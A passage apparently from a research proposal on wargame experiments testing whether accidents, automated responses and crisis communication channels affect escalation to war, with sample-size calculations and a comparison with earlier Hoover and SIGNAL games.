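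Combining these features gives eight versions of the game. People would play both countries, and neither would start with a plan for war. Teams that write their own protocols could make them forgiving, so the designers would not decide in advance that automation leads to escalation. Players could also fire deliberately and claim it was an accident. Otherwise, the other side could safely believe every apology, which no real government can do. For the same reason, the designers should not tell players how often accidents happen.

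Referees would use written tables to decide the results of attacks. Before the first game, the researchers would define war, for example as deliberate strikes by both countries on each other's territory. Each game would continue until war, a settlement, or a turn limit hidden from the players so that they could not plan for the last turn.

Let p and q be the shares of games that end in war in two groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about

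n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

games. The constant 7.85 follows from the 80% and the 5%. The war rates in the table are guesses chosen to represent plausible differences:

| Comparison | War rates | Games in each group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident or no accident | 25% and 10% | 97 | 194 |
| Automated or human response after an accident | 30% and 20% | 291 | 582 |
| No channel or a channel after an accident | 30% and 20% | 291 | 582 |

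The same 582 games could serve for the last two comparisons if the researchers divided the automated and human responses equally between games with and without a channel. With so many accident games, the first comparison would need only about 40 games without an accident, for a total of about 620. The researchers would need about 2,300 accident games to detect a difference of ten percentage points between how much a channel helps when responses are automated and how much it helps when they are human.

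With four players on each side, 620 games would need nearly 5,000 people. The Hoover Institution took about 15 months to gather 48 teams, enough for 24 two-sided games. At that pace, 620 games would take more than 30 years. With 24 games, researchers could detect a rise in the war rate from 10% only if accidents pushed it to roughly 60%.

The researchers would therefore have to use members of the public for most games and then check on a smaller sample whether experts respond differently. Goldblum, Reddie and their colleagues have shown that this scale is feasible with SIGNAL, an online wargame. They ran more than 200 games in each group to test whether adding low-yield nuclear weapons to players' arsenals makes nuclear use more likely. Goldblum and Reddie report some support for that theory, but the increase was slight and not statistically significant. If around half of the games ended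 in nuclear use, groups of that size would probably miss a difference smaller than about 14 percentage points.

Researchers could learn more from fewer games by also recording whether the victim retaliated at all, since retaliation should be more common than war. If a channel reduced retaliation after an accident from 60% to 40%, 95 games in each group would be enough to detect it, or 190 games and about 1,500 players in total. Those games would measure counter-escalation, the link with so little evidence in the historical record.
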